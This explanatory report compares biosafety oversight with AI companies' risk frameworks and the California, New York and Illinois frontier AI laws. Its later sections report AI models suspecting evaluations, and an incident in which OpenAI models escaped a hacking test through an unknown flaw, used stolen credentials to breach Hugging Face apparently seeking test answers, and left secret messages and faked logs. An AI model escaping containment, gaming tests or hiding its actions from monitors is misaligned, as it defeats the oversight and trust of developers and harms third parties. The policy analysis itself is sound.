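In December 2022 a code violation led officials in Reedley, a small city in California's Central Valley, to an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse. They found thousands of vials of biological material, including potential pathogens such as HIV, malaria and the virus that causes Covid-19, according to ABC30's *Man found guilty on 12 counts for running illegal biolab in Reedley* (2026). Jia Bei Zhu, whose Fresno company sold Covid-19 tests, ran the laboratory.

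Nobody had classified the laboratory's work because nobody responsible for biosafety knew it existed. Even if they had known, most federal biosafety rules would not have applied. HIV, malaria parasites and ordinary SARS-CoV-2 are not select agents, so a private company may possess them without registering. The biosafety manual is only advisory, and the NIH guidelines did not apply to a company without NIH funding.

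CDC sent inspectors in 2023 and found no evidence of select agents. A House committee investigated later that year, criticised CDC for refusing to test samples, and reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola", a select agent. The label does not prove that the freezer contained Ebola, but CDC could not rule it out without tests. Local authorities handled the building and its contents, and got a court's permission to destroy the material.

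The criminal case concerned COVID test fraud. Police arrested Zhu in 2023, and in May 2026 a federal jury in Sacramento convicted him on all 12 counts. The Business Journal's *Federal jury convicts Reedley biolab figure in COVID test fraud scheme* (2026) lists nine counts of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of making false statements to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He had sold more than a million tests for nearly $4 million. None of the counts was a biosafety offence, although some headlines presented the verdict as a conviction for running an illegal laboratory.

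A jury found that Zhu lied to customers and to the FDA about the tests. But this does not show that he tried to avoid the stricter biosafety tier, and he had little need to. An operator who holds no listed agent and takes no public money can stay outside the federal biosafety rules without lying.

In early 2026 the FBI and local police searched a Las Vegas house that they suspected of containing a similar laboratory linked to Zhu. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that his partner, Zhaoyan Wang, whom prosecutors charged in the Covid-19 test case, fled the United States shortly before Zhu's arrest and remains a fugitive in China. Zhu's role in the suspected laboratory was unresolved at the time of the verdict, according to NTD's *Chinese National Tied to Suspected Las Vegas Biolab Found Guilty* (2026). If investigators confirm his involvement, it will show that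 the discovery in Reedley did not lead the authorities to everything he controlled.

### The limits of rules tied to public money

Funding conditions are popular with governments because an agency can introduce them without a new law and because losing grants is a serious threat to a university.

Outside areas such as select agents, though, the main penalty is losing future funding, and its effect depends on how much the recipient needs the money. EcoHealth relied heavily on federal grants, and it dismissed its president and rewrote its policies to try to keep them. The Wuhan institute did not answer the notice proposing to bar it, and Zhu had no grant to lose.

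Funding conditions are also harder to enforce at a distance. NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute, so it depended on EcoHealth to obtain the notebooks. Official accounts of EcoHealth's contract with the institute conflict. The auditors reported that the contract gave EcoHealth the right to examine the institute's records, while NIH said that it lacked the access clause that federal rules require. Either way, a New York nonprofit would struggle to enforce a contractual right against a Chinese state laboratory during an international dispute.

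Institutions also have limited resources for applying the conditions. Gillum and Vogel describe a biosafety workforce that is ageing and often poorly paid. Research grants do not pay for these staff as part of a project, so universities must find the money elsewhere. Universities have no standard procedure for internal review, and staff have no public network for comparing decisions about dual-use work. Two universities could therefore classify the same experiment differently while each believed it was following the rules.

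The July 2026 policy would change some of these outcomes. Federally funded universities must now check all their research, so a future study like the Boston one could not go unnoticed merely because the university paid for it, although the funding ban would not stop the work. The policy would still largely not apply to a privately funded foreign laboratory like the one that made horsepox.

The policy would do nothing about a private laboratory like Reedley's. In 2025 members of Congress from California, including Jim Costa and David Valadao, introduced a bill to strengthen federal oversight of such laboratories. Canada takes another approach, requiring a licence for work with human pathogens regardless of who funds it. A similar law in the United States would have made it an offence to run the Reedley laboratory without a licence, and federal inspectors could have acted without finding a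 listed agent in its freezers. It might not have led officials to the warehouse any sooner, since a man who lied to the FDA might not have applied for a licence.

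## AI safety levels and other company risk thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no US law specified how AI companies should classify dangerous models. Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, much as a private laboratory may choose to follow the biosafety manual. It loosely modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels, with safeguards that would become stricter as models gained dangerous abilities. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

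| Level | Models it covered in 2023 |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, whose advice on weapons was too unreliable to help or no better than a search engine's |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that show low-level autonomous abilities |
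| ASL-4 and above | Undefined, because such models seemed too far off |

Before October 2024, "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the safeguards around it, as if biologists used one number for both a microbe's risk group and the laboratory that holds it. Anthropic then separated the two, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A level came to mean a set of safeguards, and a "capability threshold" described the abilities that would call for those safeguards.

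The 2024 revision also loosened the testing rules. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways it had fallen short of the first version. Its latest tests were three days late, some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and the tests in one area could not show the sixfold safety margin that the policy required. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the margin with confidence. Still, Anthropic was able to change rules it had broken, which a university that breaches NIH's guidelines cannot do.

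### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

The threshold for ASL-3 safeguards mainly concerns weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause mass casualties and use it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic said its policy required these safeguards for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The biosafety manual, by contrast, only asks laboratories in doubt to consider extra safeguards.

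The ASL-3 safeguards limit what users can get from the model and protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft by sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. To limit what users can get, classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen requests and answers for weapons content. Outside researchers earn rewards for finding ways around the classifiers, and vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began this work before any of its models needed it. That preparation probably made it easier to be cautious, because Anthropic could apply the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model needed them, without delaying the release for long.

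The company had also changed its rules in the weeks before the launch. In March 2025 it withdrew its commitment to define each level by the time it built models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". On May 14, eight days before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards.

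*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing its original commitment. One commenter asked how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differed from the model actually reaching it. The safeguards were the same either way, but treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3 meant Anthropic never had to say publicly which abilities had worried it enough to count as crossing the threshold.

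### The 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 Anthropic found it hard to show that its models were below some of the thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgements had become more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The newest version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

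It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What would cross it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection |
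| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access and autonomy for an AI to commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Large security projects, logs of all critical AI development, and outside review of its reports |

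Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy turns that standard into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. For models that have crossed the automated research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It makes no promise to delay in other cases.

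Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards, but no longer to set out what future models will need, because it came to see a fixed list of controls as "overly rigid". WHO made a similar change when it dropped the four biosafety levels in 2020. Both changes make compliance harder for outsiders to check. It is much easier to check whether a laboratory has two self-closing doors than whether a company's argument for safety is "strong", the word Anthropic's new standard depends on.

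GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* judged that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. It added that the result would depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how other companies reacted. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, so a weaker promise from the company that started the practice could spread. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among his complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions such as delaying Mythos.

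GovAI's argument is reasonable but incomplete. A promise to stop unilaterally is only useful if a company would keep it under commercial pressure, and nobody outside Anthropic could be sure it would. But the old promise at least let critics say so if Anthropic broke it.

### One model sold as two products

In spring 2026 Anthropic let only a handful of organisations use a model called Claude Mythos Preview, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider release. Less than three months later, in June, it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two models share one base model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's restrictions and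 was only for selected partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, when organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to use Mythos.

The split resembles the select agent program's exclusion of weakened strains, but a weakened strain has lost much of its ability to cause disease. Fable keeps the underlying model's abilities and uses classifiers to limit users' access to them. Someone who gets past the classifiers, or steals the weights, has the stronger version. The FBI checks people who want access to select agents, whereas Anthropic decides for itself whom to trust with Mythos.

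The classifiers can also block harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page links to an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced how often they flagged biologists' ordinary questions as dangerous.

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the two weapons thresholds, for novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The judgement is hard to make well because Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19, and a direct test would mean asking a well-funded team to build one.

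Whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold matters less than it would have under the old policy. If it had, Anthropic's own plan would have called for safeguards "at least as strong" as those it already had, applied to a wider range of uses. Anthropic thinks the hazard deserves much tougher security, enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but that is among the recommendations for the industry.

None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although hacking ability was among the reasons for having two versions. Anthropic therefore restricted its models in an area its main risk policy does not rank. A company can choose to act outside its framework in this way, but the framework does not require it to.

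### OpenAI's two tiers and the category it dropped

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) kept only the top two ratings, "High" and "Critical." A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development. The tracked categories became biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

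Removing the lower ratings was defensible because they did not lead to different safeguards. But a move from "low" to "medium" showed that a model was getting closer to the "High" threshold. Without the lower ratings, there is no such warning unless OpenAI publishes the underlying test results.

By late 2026 the company had rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Such outside support is rare for these ratings. With their safeguards off, both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack on a defended company, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access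 at the start.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public despite its "Critical" rating, the highest level. Like a BSL-4 designation, the rating requires safeguards, and the public's protection depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations. These measures can catch propagandists, but they mostly work after release. While persuasion was a tracked category, a bad enough test result could have stopped a launch.

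Persuasion fitted the 2025 criteria badly. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Manipulation tends to build up gradually and is hard to measure, so the decision was consistent with the criteria. But the criteria exclude slow, diffuse harms whatever their total size, and ordinary enforcement also handles these harms badly.

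Ten days after publishing the new framework, for example, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it acknowledged that it had no pre-release test for the problem, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. It also promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. So a company can also block launches over harms outside the top tier, but OpenAI made this promise only after the behaviour had affected users.

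The companies also set a higher threshold for catastrophe than the law does. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition. Anthropic focuses on existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents. It handles other concerns through its usage policy, which governs what customers may do, and its research on social effects.

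### Who classifies a model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. At OpenAI, the leadership decides with advice from a group of senior staff. Neither process has an equivalent of NIH, which must approve any reduction in containment under its guidelines.

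Anthropic's rules require a full outside review if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the risk report omits information a reader would need to judge it. The company decides whether the first condition is met, and its own officers, board or trust decide whether the second is. The trust can also request a review at any time.

The definition of that threshold is generous. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. That is a ninefold gain in one year and an 81-fold gain in two. Anthropic would count progress as "doubled" if it saw or expected about an 81-fold gain in one year, and if automated research plausibly explained much of the change. In July 2026 it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, reasoning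 that a steady trend gives little cause to expect an acceleration. A model could therefore do a large share of the research while other sources of progress dried up, and still stay below the threshold unless it could replace the research staff outright.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much of the outside checking. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests.

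Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict for METR on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

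If that is right, the low rating has a short life, because the abilities of the models are the part that changes fastest.

The review's three writers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto or redact their text, but it removed nothing, and the writers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic had already announced better terms. From October 15, it gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team had, and it could not veto their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist Akinai (2026).

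The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions may be justified, since publishing research shortcuts could speed up the AI race. They also mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR does not sell the models.

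Anthropic has also made mistakes in applying its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage. Like the Army's anthrax laboratory at Dugway, Anthropic had long believed that a safeguard was working, but it told the public about the mistake itself, whereas Dugway's customers did not learn of the laboratory's mistake from the laboratory.

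### What carries over from biosafety

Some of what Anthropic borrowed from biosafety works well. ASL-3 protects both conversations with users and the stored model weights, much as a biosafety level combines several protections. Anthropic also separates abilities from safeguards, as biologists do. In both fields, the safeguards can depend on the user and the task.

The comparison with biosafety levels is weaker on what counts as a hazard. Biologists can argue about the right level for a bat coronavirus, but they agree on what plague is and roughly how dangerous it is. AI companies have no agreed list of hazards. OpenAI has a formal threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's main policy does not, so a model with strong hacking skills could be in the top tier at OpenAI and unranked at Anthropic.

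A company has to test a new model to learn its abilities, and tests that are hard enough are running out. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though it thought the results fitted the existing trend. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or tool might have brought it out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good results may only show that training taught a model to do well on the tests.

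Unlike microbes, AI models may notice that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such suspicion mainly undermines tests of how a model behaves, because good conduct under observation is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere. It could also undermine tests of ability if a model deliberately did badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of testing more often than the company believes.

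Inspectors can visit select agent labs unannounced, but surprise tests are hard to run on a model that treats nearly every case as a possible test, so evaluators may learn more from records of how it behaves in real work. Those records exist only once people are using the model, after the company has already chosen its safety tier.

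## State laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their risk frameworks voluntarily and have rewritten them several times. Three states have now passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays some duties by a year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate in all three states.

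California's first attempt was stricter. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 also applies only to the largest models but relies mainly on disclosure.

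*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends that choice on the grounds that regulating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials some means of checking it. Whether this works depends on which models the law covers and which events companies have to report.

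### The legal definition of catastrophe

The three laws share their main definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

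"Catastrophic risk" has several conditions, all of which must hold. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a frontier model will play a significant part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or losses of "more than one billion dollars". The harm must arise "from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things:

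- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

Because of the condition about human oversight, human-directed misuse counts only when it involves one of the listed weapons. If criminals supervise a frontier model as it carries out a cyberattack that causes $5 billion in damage, the attack probably does not count. The gang that steals $300 from each of a million people would also fall outside the definition, even if it stole ten times as much.

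None of the laws defines a "single incident". Suppose AI agents acting alone break into 40 hospital networks over a month and cause $50 million in damage at each. The $2 billion total would pass the threshold only if a court treated the break-ins as one incident. In California and New York, a fall in share price does not count as lost property. Information that is already public in much the same form does not count as dangerous help either.

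Ordinary law still applies to everything these definitions leave out. SB 53 adds its duties to those under other laws, but it bars California's cities and counties from making new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

### Duties, audits and fines

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, on topics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

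Large frontier developers have to do more. Their frameworks must explain how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards those thresholds trigger, how they use outside assessors, how they protect model weights, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. They must summarise their risk assessments in each model's release report. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

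| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
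| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First public summary of incidents due | January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The table follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The information on Illinois fines comes from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

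A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the promises in it now have legal force. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking those promises would not in itself violate the law, although a materially false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk might.

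The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that just meets the threshold for a large developer. In California and New York, these fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model on investors' money must report incidents but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

California and New York had both considered tougher terms. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for California legislators, shows that late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version of the bill, which the committee also analysed, required yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. New York legislators cut fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and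 $3 million when they brought the act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors and developers cannot have a financial interest in each other, and a developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require them to read the documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

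The audit partly provides the independent check that Dugway's anthrax laboratory lacked. But the auditor's main task is to judge whether a company complied with the law's section on frameworks. A company could follow a weak framework and get a clean report, unless the auditor's required assessment of its internal controls exposed the problem.

New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but it does not require audits. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires companies to name their main owners and contacts, renew their registration every two years and share the cost of running the new office, which publishes a list of companies that have filed. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, a power the California law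 does not give its agency in such general terms.

### Critical safety incidents and the OpenAI break-in

Developers must report only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
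- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Under these laws, deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was injured. Under the select agent rules, laboratories must report a missing vial even if no one is harmed. None of the releases that laboratories reported to the select agent program in 2024 led to a known illness, so a rule that required actual harm would have produced none of those reports.

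California added the actual-harm condition in another late amendment, according to the committee's analysis. A slightly weaker version appears in SB 53's separate whistleblower rules, where the theft of weights also counts as a critical safety incident if it damages property.

The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company had been measuring how well the models could hack and had turned off the safety filters that normally stop them. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached a machine with internet access, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's database. They were apparently looking for answers to the test.

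At a state Assembly hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The official was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody is known to have stolen weights or suffered an injury, and there is no public evidence of damage near $1 billion.

Deception is more debatable. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's safety evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. Late in August, after the hearing, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like subverting the developer's monitoring. OpenAI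 could still argue that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and the law includes no test for deciding this.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He had an interest in saying so as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress, but the bill would at least have required outside audits. The actual investigation needed OpenAI's permission. It covered 18 days, and the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly.

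SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents that came to light in 2026, including cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta accessed outside companies' systems without authorisation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. No fine under the law was publicly known by early December, although California sued OpenAI in November over the break-in. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by January 1, 2027. Given how the office interpreted the OpenAI case, a low count would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

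The break-in increased political support for stricter rules. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, said in August that the rules should go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 18 his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Members of Congress have drafted a bill that would suspend the three state laws for three years, but its definitions drop both the "single incident" and the actual-harm conditions (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

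### The shrinking reach of 10^26

Reporting duties don't apply to models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and those models become more capable every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The table shows how much computing an ability that takes exactly 10^26 operations today would need in later years, at that rate and at a slower one.

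| | Operations needed if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Operations needed if it rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At either rate, the computation needed for the ability falls below the legal threshold almost immediately and is far below it within two years. At the sixfold rate, a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold, would match one that needed 3 × 10^26 a year earlier.

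In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Many had expected developers to put efficiency gains into ever larger training runs, which could have kept their models above the 10^26 threshold.

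Anthropic itself remains a large frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold and earns enough revenue. But most of SB 53's duties attach to individual frontier models, so the company's status does little for a model below the line:

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover a model below 10^26 from a large frontier developer? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No |
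| Publish a report when releasing the model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, only encouraged |
| Avoid false statements about the model's catastrophic risk | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes |

California's whistleblower protection still applies to models below the compute threshold because that part of the law refers to any "foundation model", whatever its training compute. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The New York and Illinois laws use the same compute threshold, and New York's applies only to frontier models, so neither would cover models below it. Illinois's auditors would have nothing to check for a model that the framework does not have to cover.

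Companies may treat models below the threshold as if the law applied to them. Anthropic has kept assessing its new models under its own policy, and a company might prefer one procedure for all its releases. But a developer that did not report an incident involving such a model would not have broken any reporting rule.

However, the legal total includes later training, and Kaplan may not have counted compute the same way. If his figures leave something out, some of these models could exceed the legal threshold. Outsiders would struggle to find out, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

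### Why legislators chose compute, and how they could replace it

California's legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compute could be counted in advance, and because it was expensive, a high threshold would spare those companies. Few models had passed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The revenue test further protects small companies, since most duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests.

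The California Department of Technology's yearly review of the definitions is meant to keep the threshold current. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presented the review as a guard against the law covering too many developers as computing got cheaper. Kaplan's figures point to the opposite problem, that leading developers can stay below the threshold. The review could address either problem, because the department must recommend definitions that fit models "at the frontier", whether that means raising or lowering the threshold.

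But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass an amendment to adopt them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about nine in the 15 months between Newsom's signature and the first review deadline. A legislative session would add more delay.

New York's original bill combined the 10^26 compute threshold with a test of more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A cost threshold would go out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because computing costs fall with cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

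A threshold based on the company would hold up better. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that ignores compute and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Under that rule, Anthropic's cheaper models would probably still be covered. But it would also cover a large company's harmless models and miss a small company that copied a dangerous model cheaply.

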